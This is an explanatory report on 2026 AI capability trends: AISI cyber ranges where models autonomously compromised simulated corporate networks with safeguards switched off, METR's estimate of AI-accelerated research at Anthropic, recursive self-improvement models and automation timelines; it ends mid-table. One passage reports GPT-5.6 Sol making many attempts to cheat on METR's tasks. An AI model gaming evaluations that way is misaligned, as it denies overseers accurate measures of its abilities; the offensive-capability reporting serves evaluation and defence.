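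In AISI's data, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. For example, AISI says a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of five to six points per doubling. Each further gain therefore costs more than the last. But even with the 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60, which many criminals could afford.

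Irregular proposes judging such spending by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In an invented example, a model uses its whole budget on every attempt. With a budget of $2, it succeeds one time in 50, so the cost per success is $100. With $10, it succeeds one time in four, at $40 per success, and with $40, it succeeds one time in three, at $120 per success. Attempts with the smallest budget end too early, while much of the largest budget is spent on attempts that have already gone wrong. An evaluator who tested only with the $2 budget would conclude that the model was nearly useless for this task, even though an attacker could get a success for $40 on average.

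With a fixed token budget, models run out of tokens on the longest tasks first, and a horizon depends heavily on those tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* covered 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. Each doubling of the time a task takes a human multiplied the fewest tokens any model needed to succeed by between 1.6 and 2. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the estimated 80% horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. At one doubling every 4.7 months, the same increase would take 13 months of progress.

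The budget also changes the apparent rate of progress, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Suppose an older model has a horizon of 15 minutes with the small budget and 30 minutes with the large one, and a model released a year later has horizons of 2 hours and 14 hours. With the small budget, the horizon grew eightfold, or one doubling every four months. With the large budget, it grew 28-fold, or one doubling every two and a half months.

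The invented figures match the size of the effect AISI found. For models released over the past year, its fitted trend was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. But the steeper trend is harder to trust, because a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task in the suite and estimating it means extending the fitted curve beyond the data. AISI had earlier reported that without any token limit, success rates were too high for it to calculate horizons.

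The later estimate of a two-hour horizon comes from a trend fitted to several models' results on the whole suite. Mythos Preview's results in spring 2026 on the six longest tasks alone might suggest a horizon of eight hours or more with 2.5 million tokens. Going from 16 minutes to two hours takes 2.9 doublings, or about 14 months at the 4.7-month rate. If the two-hour estimate refers to the models of that spring, they reached that horizon in about half the time, so progress was about twice as fast as the trend. The six tasks alone suggest it was more than three times as fast. The comparison is rough, since AISI may not have fitted the two sets of horizons in exactly the same way, but both readings put the models well ahead of the forecast.

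AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting a curve of success against computation instead of one score. It also recommends using the same range of computation and the same procedure when comparing generations of models. A flat curve needs particular care because the model may not benefit from more computation, or the procedure may have prevented the model from using it, for instance by limiting the number of steps.

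AISI found that extra tokens helped most in work that a model can check for itself, such as hacking, where an attack either succeeds or fails. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual token budget. Although newer models did better on average, they did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

### Whole attacks on simulated networks

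A model can do well on separate tasks and still fail at an intrusion, because an intrusion requires it to choose its own targets, remember what it has found and connect many steps. AISI tests this with ranges such as The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. The model starts with access to the network.

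No publicly released model had completed The Last Ones before April 2026, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*. That month, Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and finished 22 of its 32 steps on average, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. AISI then tested a newer version of the model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

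With only ten attempts each, the difference between three and six could be luck. However, the newer version of Mythos Preview also solved a range that no model had completed before. AISI notes that a later version of an existing model can noticeably change AISI's estimates of what the best models can do. This complicates forecasts that plot ability against release dates, because a model's ability can change after its release.

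Results on the ranges also show how much the 2.5-million-token limit used for the horizons understates what models can do. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens, twelve times that limit. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and thought that performance would probably keep improving with larger budgets.

Both ranges were easier to attack than a well-run company's network because they had no active defenders or defensive tools, and a model was not penalised for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. It said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, and planned to build simulations with stronger defences.

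### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and published the first results on December 1, 2026. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes the range's defences, which include a separate workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that monitors individual machines for attacks. The US security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on cyber security, helped review its security architecture.

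AISI built Zero Energy without a route to the goal, unlike its earlier ranges, and knew of no way to reach it. The models started without any login details, and their goal was to obtain a credential for the administrator account in the research part of the network. AISI told them the goal but gave them no hints.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
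| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. That time is how long the model itself worked, so it cannot be compared with the horizons.

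AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, but GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian that AISI had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". According to CursDeGuvernare, AISI also said that progress in hacking during 2026 was faster than it had forecast, even though it raised its forecasts throughout the year.

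Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the safeguards that would stop a public user from directing the models to attack a network. The monitoring software ran automatically, but there was no security team to investigate a warning or isolate a machine. AISI also had to turn off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. Finally, the models only had to obtain an administrator's credential, while a criminal would still have to find something worth stealing and get it out.

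AISI also made a mistake in the set-up that gave the models access to internal systems from the start. The models still had no login details, but they skipped the stage in which an intruder has to get past the outer machines. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's description of this starting point as "a position of assumed compromise". The results therefore show what the models could do once inside, but provide very little evidence of whether they could have got in. AISI plans to isolate the network better and test models from both outside and inside it.

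Other conditions made the test harder than many real attacks. AISI ran it with the internet off, so the models could not look anything up. The network had no employees to deceive and no neglected old systems. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports that most successful attacks still exploit known flaws, weak credentials such as passwords, or people who can be tricked (social engineering). Zero Energy offered few such openings. According to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, which cites The Guardian, the NCSC thought the test network was probably better protected than many real company networks. But it was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations rely on.

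The two Astra models succeeded in all 23 completed runs, which rules out luck, but every run was on the same network. The models might do worse against a network with different defences, especially if people were monitoring it. AISI did not measure whether the models could avoid detection or how much they could help a human attacker.

AISI considers the results a minimum, because more tokens, better supporting software or a person directing the model could all improve them. AISI also saw both Astra models form hypotheses, design experiments to test them and build their own tools, which no model had done in AISI's earlier ranges. This may matter more than the number of successful runs, because a model that can do original research has a chance even on a network where no familiar method works.

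Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* provides some independent support for a large improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. It reports that the newer model found and exploited several zero-days that the older one had missed, including flaws in widely used software and mobile systems. The targets were real products, so this result does not depend on how closely a simulated network resembles a company's. Successful runs were also considerably cheaper than with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token.

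The Jakarta Post quotes AISI as saying that there is "currently no evidence" that the acceleration in hacking ability will slow down. Zero Energy is of little use for measuring the rate of progress, because one model failed every run and the next two passed every completed run. The range was therefore saturated the first time AISI used it, and the two Astra models' results on it differ only in time and cost. AISI plans to test models from other companies, which will at least show whether only OpenAI's models have reached this level.

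### What officials expect by 2028

The NCSC forecasts attacks, while AISI tracks what models can do. Attacks and capabilities can grow at different rates, because attacks also depend on who has access to a model, what those people want and how well their targets have prepared.

The NCSC takes the probability terms in its forecasts from a scale shared across UK government intelligence work, in which "likely" means roughly 55–75%, "highly likely" roughly 80–90% and "almost certain" at least 95%. In its earlier assessment of the period to 2027, it said that AI would almost certainly continue to make parts of cyber intrusion more effective and efficient, which was a safe forecast because AI was already doing so.

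The NCSC's more recent forecasts are more specific. In a June 2026 lecture hosted by RUSI, a defence and security think tank, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne forecast that by 2028 attackers would use AI to exploit known weaknesses in old technology in the UK's critical infrastructure. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK CNI, NCSC Warns* (2026) gave the probability as "highly likely", but RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* gave it as "likely". On the NCSC's scale, "likely" means odds of about two to one, and "highly likely" means odds of more than four to one.

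On November 3, the NCSC published its annual review and *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), an assessment of the threat to 2028. In the review, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that criminals would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*. Ransomware locks up an organisation's data until it pays. Possible targets include power stations, airports and hospitals. The NCSC also expected states such as Russia and China to use AI routinely in their cyber operations. Its chief, Richard Horne, considered China the best placed to use AI against British infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*.

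The ransomware forecast does not require much further progress in AI, because the criminal who extorted 17 organisations in 2025 already used an AI agent to write malware. It is still uncertain whether someone will attack British infrastructure in this way and whether investigators will recognise AI's role. The forecast would also be hard to score. "AI-powered malware" could mean a program that queries a model while it runs, or it could mean any program that an attacker wrote with a model's help, in which case the forecast could come true without anyone noticing.

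Horne said the danger was that AI would let attackers find and exploit old weaknesses on a far larger scale, not that it would give them new methods of attack. This fits what the NCSC sees in most successful attacks, but it may understate how much models could change by the end of 2028, almost 26 months after the NCSC published its review. Horizons would grow about ninefold in that time if they doubled every eight months, and about 45-fold if they doubled every 4.7 months. The NCSC's forecast is compatible with either rate, which makes it robust, but it offers little guidance on how capable attackers' tools will be.

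The Zero Energy results came out four weeks later, and the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, responded the same day in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). As Help Net Security reports, he did not regard the test as proof that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He expected open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to have comparable skills during 2027.

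Haigh was judging what existing models could already do, while the November forecast was about what attackers will have done by 2028. He advised organisations to install security updates within hours instead of days, and to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

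## How much AI research can AI do, and does that speed up progress?

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the current speed-up comes from AI doing part of the research. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where people can agree on what counts as success. Publicly available models are still weaker than people at deciding which questions are worth asking, which open-ended research requires.

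### The length of software tasks

The longest series of measurements is METR's time horizon for software tasks. In January 2026, METR re-estimated the 50% horizons of 14 models on its enlarged task set. Five of these estimates illustrate how horizons have grown and how uncertain the measurements are.

| Model | Older task set (minutes) | Enlarged task set (minutes) | Confidence interval, enlarged set |
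|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

GPT-4's horizon fell by 35% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, mostly because the tasks were different. The trend also became steeper, because the older model's horizon fell while those of newer models rose. The choice of starting year has an even larger effect.

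| Models included | Doubling time, older set (days) | Doubling time, enlarged set (days) | Growth in a year, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 197 | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 | 17-fold |

Later results favour the faster rates. Time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original time-horizon paper came out, according to a January post for METR (2026) by one of the paper's main authors. The paper's headline doubling time of seven months would have given only 2.4-fold growth.

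In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of early models by less, so the trends in the January table are slightly too steep. But even a 20% cut equals only about a month of progress at the fastest of the three rates, so the correction matters much less than the choice of starting year.

A larger problem is the shortage of tasks that challenge the newest models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, has an interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR told people who were reading too much into the result that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." GPT-5, released six months before Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about three and a half hours. If Opus 4.6's true horizon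 is 12 hours, the best horizon doubled every three and a half months between the two releases. If it is 5 hours, the best horizon doubled about once a year, and if it is 66 hours, every six weeks.

In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with the warning about horizons above 16 hours. In June, METR could not get a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's many attempts to cheat (METR, 2026). The series therefore gives little more than a lower bound for the best models of mid-2026.

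METR published new measurements on November 20. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that are more open-ended. Some abilities are still growing exponentially. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the title of the full update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

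### From programming to research

A software task with an automatic test is only a small part of research. RE-Bench, which METR released in November 2024, was an early attempt to test AI on work closer to real research. It has seven machine-learning problems, such as making a program for graphics chips run faster, or predicting from small experiments how best to use a large training budget. When human experts and AI agents both had two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and their lead grew with more time.

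AI already beat the human baseline on short attempts when the benchmark was created, but it was unclear how long people could keep improving their results after the models stopped improving. METR has since introduced a measure of this called the *expenditure horizon*, the amount of money at which an AI and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. The AI achieves more for the same money on budgets below that amount, and the human does on larger ones.

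The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first test, which used the NanoGPT speedrun. This is a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each step. Both methods produced estimates of about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Much of that time went into ideas that failed.

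Six models then started from a record set in March 2026, and each could spend up to $10,000 per run on computing and operating costs. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Human researchers achieve a gain of about 1.3% for $3,300. The speedrun's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, but that many weren't very original.

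This was a hard test because the volunteers had already found the easy improvements. A model might do much better on a new problem that nobody has spent two years optimising. But the speedrun has an exact score, which research groups often lack.

METR's November update includes tasks that cannot be scored automatically. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers judged the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers found none of the designs useful. They still rated those from newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

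Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on whole research projects. They gave agents running on Opus 4.8 the questions behind two then unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave similar results. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and researchers may be strict judges of work on their own question. Still, the failures fit METR's results well, since the agents could build what a project needed but were weak at the research itself.

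### What the companies say about their own work

Unlike outside testers, Anthropic and OpenAI can observe how much of their own research their models do every day. All of the figures on this are self-reported.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure would be too high if those models overestimated Claude's role. Claude's share of the work may also differ from its share of the progress, because companies tend to hand over the routine parts first.

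The growth is hard to extrapolate. An S-curve through 1% in February and 26% in August would have reached 50% as early as October. In Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The blogger thezvi quotes this extrapolation in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.

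OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" in September, meaning a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. "Intern" is therefore a fair description, because such a system could save a company a lot of time but would still need researchers to choose the tasks and fix the ones that go wrong.

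In November, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate how long a research task AI can complete. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real internal work grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario would predict.

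These two claims affect forecasts differently. If real horizons are shorter but grow at the same rate, the forecast dates become later by a fixed amount. For example, a real horizon one-eighth as long is three doublings behind, which adds about a year if horizons double every four months. If real horizons also grow more slowly, the delay keeps getting longer.

The evidence for slower growth covers only four months at one company. It may also understate progress, because employees who learn that a model can handle easy jobs will start giving it harder ones of the same length. But Naam is right that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can grade. He used little or no data from Anthropic, because it has not published data of the same quality.

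### Is Anthropic really improving its models twice as fast?

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from one of the indicators in the private version that progress was 1.97 times as fast.

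The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, but Anthropic has tied extra precautions to a twofold speed-up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey.

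For the November assessment, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but supplied free use of its models.

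The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate is less precise, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

The measured acceleration also depends on how the data are analysed. Other reasonable choices gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the factor was only 1.4. METR's possible explanations for the lower figure are that Anthropic's earlier scores may understate its models' abilities, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models less to the benchmarks than other developers do.

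Some of the rise may also be a single jump. The forum commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart and found that the data fit well with a large step when the Mythos models arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Training a much larger model could cause such a step, and it might not happen again. But METR's data include three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, and their scores rule out a step without lasting acceleration. As thezvi notes, someone who looked only at public models could still have argued that there was only a step.

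METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR reasons that more staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but do not explain why it has lasted. METR guesses that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a twofold speed-up is a factor of about 1.7. The factor would be 1.2 with METR's lower figure of 1.3 for the total speed-up, and 2.4 with its upper figure of 3.

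Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify. He argued in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other companies a "roadmap" for speeding up. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

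According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. The figure comes from interviews and informal Slack polls, and METR's earlier research found that people give poorly calibrated answers to such questions. Staff also told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people rather than working on its own.

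### Why a twofold speed-up may need a tenfold gain in labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) gives an argument that makes a 12-fold increase in staff productivity roughly compatible with progress only doubling. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Cotra starts from the fact that progress comes from both better software and more training computation, and that AI research directly speeds up only the software. If each contributed one unit of progress per year, doubling the total would mean going from two units to four. Computation would still supply one, so software would have to supply three, three times as much as before. If software had supplied two-thirds of earlier progress, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's range is two to three times, which also allows for some of the speed-up having other causes.

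Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important. In the simplest version, research output is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of computing power. With no extra computing power, tripling the output takes nine times as much labour. A two- to threefold speedup in software progress therefore corresponds to four to nine times as much labour.

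Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more work. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten for this reason, but stresses that it is very uncertain.

The estimate is close to the staff's own figure of 12, but the agreement is weak support for either. Cotra's answer depends strongly on how much computing power matters. If experiments had a weight of only one-quarter and labour three-quarters, tripling output would take 4.3 times as much labour instead of nine times.

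A tenfold gain also requires AI to speed up nearly everything researchers do, including reading, planning and deciding what to try next, as well as coding. In a discussion of what Anthropic's code output implies for research, prompted by an analysis by Kwa, one commenter considered researchers who spend half their time coding, in projects that need coding and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, they could do at most twice as much. Kwa works at METR, and he notes that others there disagree with his modelling.

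This is difficult to reconcile with METR's finding that models are still poor at designing evaluations. Part of the explanation may be that Anthropic's staff use better models than the public ones in METR's November update. They may also choose tasks that suit the models and keep control of the judgments that the models get wrong. But they may also be less productive than they think.

### Does faster research feed on itself?

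If AI speeds up research and the research produces better AI, progress could keep accelerating. It could also slow down despite AI's help, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. A simple mathematical model gives the precise condition for acceleration.

Let C be the total research effort so far and A the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much ability a company gets from a given amount of computing power. Suppose that

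A = C^r

where r says how well effort pays off. With r = 0.7, twice as much total effort makes the software 1.6 times as efficient, and with r = 1.4 it makes it 2.6 times as efficient. Suppose also that AI does all of the research, and that twice as efficient software supplies effort at twice the rate. Effort then accumulates at rate A.

To double A, the total effort C has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the doubling before it. But the AI is now twice as efficient and supplies effort twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

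2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

times as long as the last. At r = 0.7 this factor is 1.35, at r = 1 it is exactly 1, and at r = 1.4 it is 0.82. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three are as follows.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 months | 16 | 22 | 29 | 79 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 48 months |
| 1.4 | 12 months | 10 | 8 | 7 | 37 months |

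Even when AI does all the work, progress speeds up only if r is above 1, and it slows down if r is below 1. At r = 1.4, an unlimited number of doublings occurs within 67 months in the model. No real process can do that, so some factor missing from the model would have to limit progress first, and the important question is how much progress would happen before then.

Nobody knows r precisely. Estimating it requires data on how much effort went into research and how much more efficient the software became, and companies keep most of that data private. The value of r may also fall over time as researchers use up the better ideas.

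The usual objection is that research needs computing power for experiments as well as ideas, and better software does not build new data centres. In the square-root version, with a fixed supply of computing power, doubling A raises the rate of effort by only 41%. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r) / √2 times as long as the last. At r = 1.4, each doubling takes 16% longer than the last, whereas without the computing constraint it would take 18% less time. Progress accelerates only if r is above 2.

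However, more efficient software also reduces the computation each experiment needs. If a company can train the same small test model with half the computation, it can run twice as many tests on the same chips. If the computation needed per experiment falls at the same rate as A rises, the original formula holds again. This reply is convincing for small experiments, but less so for experiments that only work at the scale of the newest models, because those models keep getting larger. Companies are also still buying chips, which adds progress that doesn't depend on the feedback.

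METR looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic and found no sign that shortages of computing power, data or new algorithms would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It is not confident in this assessment because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as more information came in, according to thezvi, who quotes the findings. Anthropic also removed the detailed analysis. METR concludes that there is a significant risk of even faster progress.

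The model describes a company where AI does all the research, which is not yet the case at Anthropic. While people remain essential, part of the research effort grows only as fast as the company can hire, which weakens the feedback. A twofold speed-up over one year doesn't show that r is above 1, because suddenly adding a large amount of AI labour would also speed up progress for a while at r = 0.7. Telling whether r is above 1 would require seeing whether the pace keeps rising after the initial gain.

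### When forecasters expect research to be automated

People who give dates for "automated AI research" often mean different things by the term. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, separates two stages. A company with an *automated coder* would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A company with a *superhuman AI researcher* would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI.

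In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR's enlarged task set and results from new models led them to expect horizons to double every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change is an opinion about what a horizon means, which no measurement of horizons could confirm. At a constant doubling time of four months, it alone brings the date forward by about six months.

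By August, the group preferred a new method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, objected that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now start from uplift, which is how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they estimate how fast the uplift minus 1 doubles and extend that trend. For example, if programmers work 1.5 times as fast today and the excess over 1 doubles every six months, they will work twice as fast in six months, three times as fast in 12 and five times as fast in 18. Uplift is closer than a horizon to what they want to predict, but the method depends on estimates that often come from the programmers themselves. The new method made their forecasts only slightly earlier.

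METR's assessment of Anthropic had a much larger effect. Until then, Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected one in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. They calculated that METR's estimates put AI's contribution five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They also warned that they had published quickly and that the modelling might contain errors.

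| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2026 | Automated coder | Median of mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | AI builds its successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, roughly 60% by the end of 2028 |

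OpenAI's date is a target, so it reflects ambition as well as expectation. The goal is a model that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment", according to The Indian Express. A model could meet that description while people still do much of the work, so the target is easier to reach than the AI Futures milestone. The probabilities from Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, are for a milestone that allows no human help, and The Decoder reported them in May, well before METR's assessment.

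In September, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Clark, published a paper on the pace of AI development. They wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, Exame reported. AI that could do this would still fall short of a superhuman AI researcher, because a company might still need people to decide which projects to start.

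The November forecasts are not independent, because Lifland and colleagues and Cotra all revised their expectations after reading the same METR assessment. METR's estimate could be much too high, in which case their forecasts would all be wrong. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt, who helped Cotra with her modelling, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The lowest speed-up that would not surprise METR, with 80% of it due to AI, falls within that range.

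Cotra calls her own conclusion, superintelligence within a year, a naive extrapolation that holds if the acceleration compounds. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi thinks people are right to move their forecasts earlier but that some have gone too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one had arrived by the end of 2028.

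## How fast is AI improving at advanced mathematics?

When Epoch AI launched the hardest part of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, the best AI system could solve about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected version. Yet when Epoch AI gave the same model 68 problems that nobody had solved, it solved only two within the standard budget. By late November, AI had contributed to a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

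### How FrontierMath works

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. Epoch AI has published only 12 of the 338 problems, so models are unlikely to have seen the solutions in their training data. Every problem has a definite answer, often a whole number or a formula. The model can write and run code while working on a problem, and it may use up to a million tokens per problem. It then submits a short program that produces its answer, and a computer checks the answer. Nobody grades the reasoning, so a model can get credit for an answer it can't prove.

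According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1 to 3 of the FrontierMath benchmark range from undergraduate problems to ones suited to an advanced graduate student. Tier 4, which began with 50 problems, is research-level mathematics. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. It was reasonable to expect Tier 4 to remain difficult for AI systems, since its problems were new and the best system at launch could solve only two or three of them.

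OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions. This raised the suspicion that its models might have an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't, the opposite of what cheating would produce. With so few problems, the difference could be due to chance.

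### Projecting the date of saturation

| Date | System | Tier 4 score | Problem set |
|---|---|---|---|
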